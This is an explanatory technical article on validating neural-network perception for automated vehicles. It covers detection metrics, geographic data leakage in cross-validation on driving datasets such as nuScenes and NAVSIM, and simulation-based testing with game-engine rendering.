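# Safety validation of learned perception in automated vehicles: simulation, cross-validation and sensitivity analysis

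## What learned perception does and what its validation must show

Safety validation of learned perception gathers evidence that the neural networks in an automated vehicle detect road users, signs and free road well enough for the vehicle to drive without unreasonable risk. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the surroundings. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its rules come from training on examples rather than being written by hand. Developers collect images with the right answers, called ground truth, which are often boxes that people have drawn around every car and pedestrian. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the ground truth. Testers later score the finished network against ground truth for other images.

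Every such network makes some errors. Validation has to establish how often they occur, and whether they fall where they can hurt someone.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

A modular driving system passes data through a chain of separately built parts. These are usually perception, prediction, planning and control, in that order, with a localisation layer that tracks the vehicle's position on a map (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

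Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h and a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The camera delivers a frame, a grid of colour values. A detector, usually a neural network, turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops boxes below a confidence threshold. A tracker then links each remaining box to boxes from earlier frames to estimate the pedestrian's path and speed. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a pipeline of this kind for a simulated car, with lidar in place of the camera. Their tracker computed speed from the distance between an object's last two box centres, and it passed an object on only after four consecutive frames. That rule filters out momentary false alarms, but it can delay the car's reaction when a detection flickers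 on and off. The planner uses the tracks to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away a pedestrian must be detected for an automatic emergency stop from 30 km/h. The car travels 3.3 metres during 0.4 seconds of processing and 11.8 metres while braking on a road with little grip (a friction coefficient of 0.3). The calculation adds 4 metres for the distance between the rear axle and the front of the car, and a margin of 2 metres. With the first two distances rounded up, the total is 22 metres. On these assumptions, a car that first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres cannot stop in time.

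End-to-end systems replace the chain with one network, or several jointly trained ones, that turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. End-to-end designs vary widely, and many still produce object lists or maps of occupied space along the way (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The robotaxi operator Waymo places its own design between the two types. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that also outputs explicit objects, plus a separate layer of software that checks each planned path. A Waymo vice president told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet the company's safety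 bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that this argument suits Waymo, which has a head start. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are nonetheless building end-to-end systems.

A tester can check a system that outputs objects by comparing them with the objects that were really there. If the system outputs only steering, the tester can judge only the driving, and the system may drive well on a test route by using a shortcut. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model can rely on the car's own speed or on route signals and make too little use of the images.

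### Scoring a detector

A detected box rarely matches the true one exactly, so testers measure the overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detected box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 0.5 for the Pascal VOC benchmark and 0.7 for KITTI, a driving benchmark. The detected box is therefore a hit under the Pascal VOC threshold, but under the KITTI threshold it counts as both a missed car and a false alarm.

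Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a scene contains 10 pedestrians and the detector returns 9 boxes, 8 of which match, precision is 8/9 ≈ 0.89 and recall is 8/10 = 0.80.

Both figures move with the confidence threshold. A lower threshold lets more boxes through, which raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision condenses this trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes:

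| Confidence of the box | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each pedestrian the detector finds adds 0.25 to recall, and this gain is multiplied by the precision at that point. The fourth pedestrian, whom the detector never found, adds nothing. Average precision is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over object classes, so if the detector reached 0.89 for cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.79.

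### A good average and a dangerous detector

None of these formulas includes the distance to the pedestrian. Feifel and colleagues sorted the clearly visible pedestrians in the validation images of CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, by their height in the image. They counted 348 in the foreground, meaning within about 22 metres, and 1,269 in the background. Two detectors that each miss 16 of these 1,617 pedestrians both have a recall of 99%. If one misses only background pedestrians, it misses 1.3% of them and finds everybody within the stopping distance. If the other misses only foreground pedestrians, it misses 4.6% of them, or about one in 22 of the people the car is closest to hitting.

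The effect also appears with real detectors. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs, and first scored them the usual way, by miss rate averaged over nine permitted levels of false alarms. The four designs averaged 9.1%, 10.5%, 11.0% and 11.6%. They then scored only foreground pedestrians and counted only "ghosts", boxes with no pedestrian nearby, as false alarms. The design that had been last moved up to second with 1.9%, and its confidence interval overlapped that of the leader, which had 1.6%. The design that had been second fell to last with 2.8%.

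Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, which accepts almost every box. Low thresholds also produce false detections. With each detector's threshold set to minimize foreground misses, even the detector with the fewest false detections averaged 0.48 per image, or about one in every two images. The study scored single images, so a tracker would remove some of these, but a car could not brake for every one that remained.

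Several groups have proposed metrics that weight objects by how dangerous it would be to miss them. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) assigns each object a criticality and defines *safety-weighted recall* as the total criticality of the detected objects divided by that of all objects present. With one near pedestrian of weight 1 and nine distant ones of weight 0.1, a detector that misses only the near one has an ordinary recall of 0.90 but a weighted recall of 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. Volk and colleagues go further with a metric that estimates how hard the car would hit an undetected object and sets the factor for that frame to zero if a death is likely. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) applies the same idea to training by giving endangered pedestrians more weight, and reports fewer misses in the safety-critical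 zone without a loss of overall performance. All such scores depend on the chosen weights, and poorly chosen weights can hide a failure just as an unweighted average can.

Ordinary averages are still informative. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 detectors one at a time in a simulated car and counted collisions over 36 routes. Average precision correlated with the collision count at 0.90 (in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect linear relation), and a version that gave nearby objects more weight reached 0.955. These figures probably overstate how well the metrics predict collisions. The detection scores came from the same drives that produced the collisions, and half of the detectors were snapshots from midway through training, which the team included to widen the spread in performance. A score that distinguishes a half-trained detector from a fully trained one may be of little help in choosing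 between two good ones.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses fixed inputs, such as recorded images, so the system's output does not affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its perception and its actions change the next input. Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute the detection scores for a model and three days to drive it through the simulated routes. But only a closed-loop test can show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes, and when the test is run in simulation, any mismatch between the simulator and the road can affect the result.

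Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for end-to-end systems. Among seven systems, the one whose planned paths were closest to those of human drivers had the second-worst closed-loop driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, although the seven pairs in its table give −0.14. With so few systems, neither value differs reliably from zero. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, matched the closed-loop ranking much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. That result concerns driving scores in general more than safety, because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving and the open-loop collision component alone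 correlated with it at only 0.45.

### Why older safety methods fit badly

Verification checks a product against its written specification, while validation checks that it does its job safely in actual use. For an automated vehicle, actual use means driving within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic the system is designed for. A system designed for motorways is not claimed to be safe on mountain roads. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Waymo's service in Austin began in a limited area, which the company enlarged as operating data came in.

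Conventional vehicle software starts from a specification, and ISO 26262, the main standard for its functional safety, assumes that each stage of development can be checked against the one before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains why this assumption fails for perception. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear requirement, but no set of rules states which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, and the task may be "inherently unspecifiable". A set of examples replaces the specification, and it is always incomplete. Partial rules are still possible. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a height check can remove some false alarms.

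Source code review does not help either, because a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, as Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) observe in *Safely Entering the Deep*. Retraining on slightly different data can change the weights completely, so an assessment of one version carries over poorly to the next. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that half of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends cannot be used without a specification. If the implementation is not interpretable, three quarters of the verification methods cannot be used, though testing is hardly affected.

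Validation therefore relies mostly on testing, but a test score predicts later performance only if the later images come from the same distribution as the test images. That distribution shifts as roads change. For example, electric scooters appeared after developers had compiled many detection datasets, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label the riders as pedestrians.

The scooter example comes from four engineers at Bosch, the car-parts supplier. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, list fourteen sources of weakness in perception networks:

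| Group | Concern | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | Nobody can describe every relevant detail of the road environment |
| | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Finite data leave gaps, above all for rare events |
| | Distributional shift over time | Seasons, fashions and vehicles change, and sensors age |
| Data | Leakage | Test data overlap with training data |
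| | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both training and scores |
| | Data biases | Some groups, such as wheelchair users, appear rarely |
| | Domain mismatch | Development data differ from what the vehicle's sensors deliver |
| Network | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Design choices have side effects that tests may not reveal |
| | Uncertainty quantification | A confidence of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right |
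| | Brittleness | Small changes in the input cause large changes in the output |
| | Incomprehensibility | People cannot follow how the network reaches an output |
| Evaluation | Misaligned intention, specification and implementation | What developers want, write down and obtain are three different things |
| | Safety-agnostic evaluation | Average scores treat all errors alike |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Test sets contain too few unusual scenes |

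A safety concern, such as a gap in the training data, becomes a danger only through a chain of events. If the training data contain no example of a certain kind of stop sign, the network might fail to recognise one on the road, and the car would drive on. If the network instead mistook the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car would still stop. A count of perception errors therefore does not measure risk, and validation has to connect the two.

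### Three methods and their questions

Cross-validation estimates how well a network will perform on new data of the kind already collected. Developers repeatedly train the network on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The estimate holds only if they prevent data leakage. Some authors also use "cross-validation" for checking a simulator against real tests, but "paired test" is a clearer name for that check. In a paired test, testers run the same scene in simulation and in reality and compare the results case by case.

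Simulation tests what the system would do in situations too rare or too dangerous to record. Waymo (2026) gives a tornado and an encounter with an elephant as examples from its own simulator. Some simulations produce artificial sensor data for the network to process, while others skip the sensors and use a perception error model to generate the mistakes a network would probably make.

Sensitivity analysis identifies the conditions that most affect the perception system's output. Testers vary factors such as fog density or the height of the sun and measure how much each changes the output, alone and in combination with others.

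## Cross-validation on recorded driving data

Labelled images are expensive, and developers cannot train a network on the images they hold back to test it. Cross-validation eases this conflict by training several networks, each with a different part of the data held out.

### The k-fold procedure

1. Shuffle the n labelled images and divide them into K equal parts, called folds. K is often 5 or 10.
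2. Set the first fold aside and train a network on the others.
3. Run this network on the first fold and compute a loss for each image, a number that measures how wrong the output is.
4. Repeat with every other fold, training a new network from scratch each time.
5. Average the n losses.

Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, write the result as

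CV = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where yᵢ is the ground truth for image i, ŷᵢ is the output of the network that did not train on that image's fold, and L is the loss. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 images into five folds of 200 and counts an image as 1 if the network misses a pedestrian in it and as 0 otherwise. If the five networks fail on 18, 22, 20, 25 and 15 images, the estimate is 100/1,000 = 10%.

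None of those five networks goes into a car. The developer usually trains a final one on all 1,000 images, and the 10% may not be a good estimate of that network's error rate. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models that the same training procedure would produce from many datasets of the same kind, rather than the error of the final model. Once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the final model's own error. If two datasets had the same inputs but independent measurement noise, the score computed on one would estimate the error of either dataset's model equally well. The proof covers linear models only, but it gives no reason to expect cross-validation to work better for deep networks, whose errors also change with the random numbers used in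 training.

The usual error bars on cross-validation estimates are also unreliable. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The losses are correlated because each data point is used for both training and testing, but the standard formula treats them as independent.

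### Why large networks usually get one split

Training time is the main obstacle to cross-validation. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained their end-to-end planner DrivoR for 25 passes through the data. Each pass took about 1.5 hours on four A100 graphics processors, so training one network took about 37.5 hours. Ten-fold cross-validation would take almost 16 days on the same hardware, and developers compare many variants before choosing one.

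Public datasets therefore come with a fixed split, which also lets different groups compare results. nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each. *DAMap* (2025) follows the usual split of 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation (tuning the design) and 150 for the final test. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls the part used for tuning a "cross-validation subset", although the same data is used for tuning throughout, with no rotation between subsets.

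With a single split, the test score belongs to the network that was tested, so it applies to the shipped product as long as nobody retrains it. This is an advantage for safety work, but the score depends on which scenes were in the test set. Reusing a test set also makes its scores less trustworthy. Abrecht and colleagues point out that even when competition organisers withhold the test data, entrants learn about it from the scores of their successive submissions. This may not change which model wins, but it can make the winning score unreliable.

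### Near-copies and the effective sample size

nuScenes provides labels twice a second, or 40 labelled frames per scene. At 30 km/h a car moves about 4 metres between two of them, and when it waits at a red light it does not move at all. If a developer shuffled these frames into ten folds, each neighbour of a test frame would have a 90% chance of being in the training data. The chance that at least one of the two neighbours is there would be 1 − 0.1² = 99%. The network could then score well by recalling a nearly identical picture. This is data leakage in its plainest form.

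Correlation remains a problem even when whole scenes stay on one side of the split, because 40 similar frames carry less information than 40 unrelated ones. Let m be the number of frames per scene and r the correlation between the errors on two frames of the same scene. If different scenes are independent, the variance of the average error over n frames is (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r), where σ² is the variance for a single frame. Independent frames would give σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

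n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With a correlation r of 0.5, 40,000 frames in scenes of 40 are equivalent to 40,000/20.5, or about 1,950, independent frames. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and a tester has to estimate r from the network's actual errors. The equivalent number would be about 8,200 if r were 0.1, and 1,000, the number of scenes, if r were 1.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. Treating 40,000 frames as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.3 percentage points. If correlation between frames reduces the effective sample to 1,950, the margin grows to ±1.3 points. The 6,000 frames in the nuScenes validation set would count as about 290 effective frames, with a margin of ±3.4 points, which is wider than many published improvements.

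Labelling more frames from the same drives hardly increases the effective sample size. At ten frames per second instead of two, the dataset would have 200,000 frames, but the formula gives an effective size of about 1,990. Only new drives add much, and even they are not fully independent if they pass through the same streets.

### Choosing what to hold out

Grouped cross-validation assigns whole groups of related frames to a fold. The choice of group determines what is new to the network at test time:

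| Unit kept in one fold | New at test time | Question the score addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Almost nothing | How well does the network recall its recordings? |
| Whole drive | Traffic, light and weather of that day | How will it do on another day in the same streets? |
| District | Streets and buildings as well | How will it do elsewhere in the same cities? |
| City | Local road design, signs and habits as well | How will it do in a city it has never seen? |

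Leave-one-city-out cross-validation holds out each city in turn for testing and averages the scores. Some datasets are already divided by city. For example, Abrecht and colleagues note that Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, assigns each city to a single split.

The right row depends on where the vehicle will drive, and it is not always the strictest. Yuval and Rosset show that cross-validation on correlated data is unbiased if a held-out image is related to the training folds in the same way as a future image will be related to the training data, and biased otherwise. A robotaxi that keeps returning to the streets where its developer collected the training data resembles the second row, and the estimate can legitimately include the benefit of knowing those streets. For a car sold for use on any road, random folds or folds by drive will overstate its performance.

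When the relations differ, Yuval and Rosset add a correction w to the ordinary estimate. It applies to losses of the form L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ)·y + L₃(y), which include squared error and the common measures of classification error:

w = (1/n) Σ Cov(L₂(ŷᵢ), yᵢ) − Cov(L₂(ŷₜ), yₜ)

The first term measures how closely predictions follow the true values within cross-validation, and the second measures how closely they will do so on future data, marked t. For squared error, L₂(ŷ) is 2ŷ. If the covariance between predictions and true values is 0.04 in the folds but 0.01 at new places, the correction is 2 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.06, which raises an estimated error of 0.10 to 0.16.

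The second covariance is hard to estimate because the tester has no labels from the new places. Yuval and Rosset derive it from a statistical model of the correlations. Their general method generates artificial datasets from that model, which can take too much computing time in realistic cases, so they also offer faster approximations. The correction does not apply directly to average precision, which is computed by ranking all boxes in a test set together, not by averaging losses per image. For detectors, it is simpler to hold out the right groups.

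Error bars also require grouping the data by drive. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) uses a bootstrap that randomly draws whole drives from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many drives as the original, then recomputes the score. The middle 95% of the scores from 2,000 repetitions form the interval. To compare two networks, the team scores both on the same resampled drives, so that an unusually easy or hard drive affects both. The bootstrap measures variation due to the choice of test drives but not variation due to training, so the team also trained two of its four models three times on each split.

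### Maps recalled from training

The clearest evidence of geographic leakage comes from online mapping, where a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor data. As in detection, the score is average precision, but a drawn line counts as a hit if it lies close enough to the true one.

The original nuScenes split separates scenes by time. This prevents the same car in the same position from appearing in both training and test data, which is enough for a fair test of many detectors. But the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly, and streets do not change between visits. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *StreamMapNet* that 85% of the area covered by the validation scenes also appears in the training scenes. For Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, the figure is 54%. They then trained and tested three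 mapping networks on a nuScenes split with only 11% overlap. The mAP fell from 62.9 to 33.9 for their own network, from 48.7 to 20.9 for a second and from 40.9 to 18.0 for a third.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) created new splits for both datasets and found the same pattern in more networks. On the new splits, the mapping network MapTRv2 dropped from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The paper also held out whole cities and averaged over the folds, one of the few uses of actual cross-validation in this field. MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. The three Argoverse 2 folds ranged from 40.5 to 48.8, so testing on only one of them could have given a result several points above or below the average.

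One of their experiments shows this memorisation. Only some nuScenes frames have object labels, but the map provides ground truth for the frames in between. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives improved MapTRv2 by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic split. The extra frames helped the network recognise places it had seen in training but did little to help it map new ones.

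Leakage can also mislead designers about which features help. On geographic splits, the ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, but some features that had looked useful no longer helped. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split. On the geographic split of Argoverse 2, the score was 48.8 with or without the depth task.

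The old and new splits have different validation scenes, so part of each drop in these comparisons could be due to harder scenes in the new split. Harder scenes are unlikely to be the main cause, given the size of the drops and the results of the experiment with extra frames. Researchers have nevertheless been slow to change splits. *DAMap* kept the original one two years after the problem became known, although *D2HDMap* (2026) adopts a geographic split because of the leakage.

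The extent to which the problem affects the detection of road users is less clear. Yuan and colleagues expected little effect, because the cars and pedestrians at a place differ from one visit to the next. Poh and colleagues provide a first check with SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path. Under a geographic split of nuScenes, its map score fell by 59%, from 55.1 to 22.3, and its detection score fell by 22%, from 41.8 to 32.8. Here too the validation scenes differ between the splits, so the 22% may include a difference in difficulty, but the drop is too large to assume that detectors are unaffected.

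### The NAVSIM experiment

Poh and colleagues removed the problem of unequal test scenes in their main experiment, which uses NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving. The planner receives the sensor data for one moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program then scores the path from 0 to 100 while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score rewards progress, comfort and distance from other objects. It drops to zero if the path leaves the drivable area, and collisions that the car causes lower it, sometimes to zero.

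In the original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The team made a new geographic split in which only 0.2% do and every part includes all four cities (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore). They trained one version of each planner on the original training set and another on the geographic one, which is about the same size. They then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version from the original split, unlike the other, had often trained on other drives through the same places.

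| Planner | Input | Original split | Geographic split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | Own motion only | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP has no sensor data from which it could recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points indicates how much the change of training data matters apart from memory of places. The other three models lost more than twice as much.

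Using the same scenes for both versions changed the result considerably. When the team scored each version on its own test set, as in a benchmark, Latent TransFuser appeared to lose only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP to gain 2.3. The new test set was easier in some respects, which hid most of the effect.

The team then divided the scenes by whether a drive from the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points at the 6,769 places where one had, and by 0.7 points at the other 1,172, where the interval included zero. For DrivoR, the differences were 4.0 and 0.3 points. Latent TransFuser's original version was 5.0 points better at visited places but 2.8 points worse at unvisited ones, a reversal that came from about ten drives of one vehicle in Singapore. Almost two thirds of the unvisited places are in Singapore, which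 could have distorted the comparison, but the contrast also appears within Boston and Pittsburgh, although it is unclear for DrivoR in Boston.

Most of the lost points came from complete failures, meaning scenes with a score of zero. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. In the remaining scenes, no planner lost more than 1.4 points on average. Almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss came from paths that left the road by more than half a metre. A drop of a few points in the average score thus corresponds to about twice as many serious errors, and the increase in errors is more relevant to safety than the drop in score.

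### Road that no camera sees

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also produce a map of their surroundings, which the team scored separately by intersection over union. About 65% of the map area lay outside the camera images or behind obstacles. Latent TransFuser gives the clearer evidence because it uses only camera images from the current frame. Its score for visible road fell from 0.63 after training on the original split to 0.54 after training on the geographic split, while its score for road hidden from the cameras fell from 0.59 to 0.40.

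DiffusionDrive's original version scored slightly higher on lane centre lines that no camera could see (0.35) than on visible ones (0.32), while the geographic version scored 0.10 and 0.13 respectively. In some scenes, the original versions also omitted stretches of drivable road that are missing from the ground truth, although the geographic versions drew them from the same images. The original versions had apparently learned the labels for each location, including labels that the images contradict.

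Training the networks to draw maps does not cause the gap. Removing the map task from training left the gap between the two versions of DiffusionDrive at 5.5 points and increased the gap for Latent TransFuser from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, also lost points.

The NAVSIM score rates a planned path, so it measures perception only indirectly. A planner can draw a poor map and still choose a good path. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced DrivoR's view of the current scene with stored camera data from earlier drives at the same location. The stored data can show where the road runs, but not the cars and pedestrians that are there now. With this data, DrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with working cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored data. It scored this well partly because it drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense,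 and partly because the car's own speed and acceleration at the start often revealed that the human driver was already braking.

A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a network detects road users. Bench2Drive, which has longer closed-loop routes in simulated traffic, was harder to drive from memory, and the same substitution cut the driving score there from 61.0 to 34.7.

### The contrary result from Pittsburgh

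Löwens and colleagues also tested whether DrivoR had memorised its test locations, and concluded that this was unlikely to explain its performance. When they removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data and tested only on Pittsburgh, the score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test with two held-out towns in Bench2Drive, the score was 61.0 before and 61.2 after.

They used NAVSIMv2, which scores the planner in two stages. The first uses recorded camera images, and the second uses images rendered from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, from positions the recording car never occupied. Poh and colleagues reply that memory of a place should help most on recorded scenes, and repeated the Pittsburgh test on recorded scenes alone. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, DiffusionDrive fell from 85.8 to 75.0 on the city's NAVSIMv1 test scenes, and Latent TransFuser fell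 from 79.4 to 68.8. Both lost less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which uses no sensors, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so about a third of the drop may have causes other than recognising places. On the recorded first stage of NAVSIMv2, the two planners with sensors lost 19.4 and 15.9 points.

The reply does not settle the matter, because no experiment has yet changed only one thing at a time. Poh and colleagues did not run DrivoR in the Pittsburgh test, nor did they run any planner on the rendered images. The first stage of the test that Löwens and colleagues used has 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes from 19 drives, and with so few drives a rise of 3.7 points could easily be chance. A benefit from memory as large as DiffusionDrive's would be harder to miss. Most plausibly, planners do memorise places, and this helps on recorded scenes but helps less or not at all once the viewpoint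 leaves the recorded path. For recorded data, which cross-validation uses, the evidence favours Poh and colleagues, because their comparison covers more scenes and planners and the effect appears where a memory of the place should produce it.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A held-out city is recorded with the same cameras and labelled by the same rules as the training data, but testing on a different dataset changes these too. This is closer to what happens when a manufacturer fits a network into a new car model or enters a new country, but it makes a drop in the score harder to explain. Abrecht and colleagues list several possible sources of such a mismatch, including the region, the type of camera and the image processing. Differences in labelling can also look like network errors, for example if one dataset counts a parked bicycle as a road user and another does not.

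Common data formats make such tests easier to run. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one, UniOcc, which standardizes several real and synthetic datasets for this purpose.

Löwens and colleagues took planners trained on NAVSIM and ran them, without further training, in a simulator built from nuScenes recordings. DrivoR reached a driving score of 36.4, close to the 36.7 of UniAD, an older planner trained on nuScenes itself. DrivoR beats UniAD by about ten points on NAVSIMv1, however, so it may have lost performance in the transfer. The scenarios were also undemanding. They came from 12 mostly straight routes, and DrivoR scored 29.1 without camera input, so its cameras added only 7.3 points. Both datasets also include driving in Boston and Singapore. The test mainly shows that a planner can cope with a different set of cameras on easy roads, and it does not score perception separately.

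Lilja and colleagues' folds are more informative about perception in unfamiliar cities, although they concern only maps. The results also suggest that variety in the training data matters, because networks trained on several American cities lost much less performance in a new city than networks trained on parts of Boston and Singapore.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

Every method in this section rearranges existing recordings. If a dataset contains no snow, no fold does either, and a detector that fails completely in snow gets the same score as one that works in it. More data of the same kind narrows the error bars but doesn't fill that gap. Abrecht and colleagues add that rare but severe events can matter as much for safety as frequent mild ones. A test set may contain a handful of these severe events or none, which is far too few to bound the rate of rare failures.

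Testers can get a hint of how a network might perform in an unrecorded condition by leaving a recorded condition out of training and then testing on it. Singapore, for example, is the only one of the four NAVSIM cities with left-hand traffic. Training a network without the Singapore data and testing on it would show how much performance drops under an unfamiliar traffic rule. Night drives or heavy rain can be held out in the same way. But such a test needs recordings of the held-out condition, and the drop in one condition does not predict the drop in another. To learn how a network performs in snow, a developer has to record snow or produce it artificially.

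## Testing with simulated sensor data and simulated perception errors

Testers can simulate conditions and events that their recordings lack, such as a snowstorm or a jaywalking pedestrian. They either generate artificial sensor data and run the real perception network on it, or use a perception error model to supply the planner with realistic errors. Sensor simulation can reveal that a detector fails in low sun. An error model can only show how the car responds to the kinds of failure that testers have already measured, but it needs far less computing time.

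### One simulated test from start to finish

The tester first writes a scenario description, for example a straight street, a car driving at 30 km/h and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The description leaves some values open, such as the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the colour of her coat, the height of the sun and the density of fog. Choosing a value for each gives a concrete test, such as one where she appears at 30 metres in a dark coat, with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon and no fog.

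The simulator then advances in short steps, here of a tenth of a second. Each step runs as follows:

1. The simulator places every object for that moment and renders the image that the car's camera would record.
2. The perception network, the same one that would run in the vehicle, processes the image and returns boxes with confidences.
3. A scoring program compares these boxes with the true ones. The simulator placed the pedestrian itself, so her true position is exact and nobody has to label the image.
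4. The tracker and planner use the network's boxes, never the true ones, to choose a path and a speed.
5. A model of the vehicle's motion computes where the car will be a tenth of a second later, and the next step starts from there.

The last step makes this a closed-loop test. For an open-loop test, the tester renders a fixed series of images and stops after the scoring.

Suppose the network first detects the pedestrian after 0.3 seconds, when she is 27.5 metres away. Under the earlier assumptions about processing time and braking, but without the rounding and the 2-metre margin, the car needs 19.1 metres to stop, so it stops 8.4 metres short of her. If glare delays the first detection to 1.5 seconds, only 17.5 metres remain, which is 1.6 metres too few, and the car hits her at about 11 km/h. The tester can then raise the simulated sun or change the pedestrian's coat and rerun the scene.

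Even with exact ground truth, the tester has to decide how much of a person must be visible before a missed detection counts as an error, because the simulator's list also includes people whom the van hides completely.

### Rendering with a game engine

CARLA, the open-source simulator that Schreier and colleagues used for driving tests of their 16 detectors, runs on a commercial game engine. Artists build streets, cars and people as three-dimensional models, and the engine computes the view from the camera. The tester can change anything in the scene, including the weather, the light and the camera's position on the car.

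A physical camera model has to trace light from the sun or a lamp through air, rain or fog to a surface, then through the lens to the image sensor. Haghighi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods for Autonomous Driving*, note that precise models need a lot of computation. Game engines simplify lighting and shadows because they have to draw many images per second. They also typically store each colour in only 256 steps, which loses detail in glare and deep shadow. Slower rendering programs compute light more accurately, and developers can add sensor noise, blur and the colour fringes that a real lens produces.

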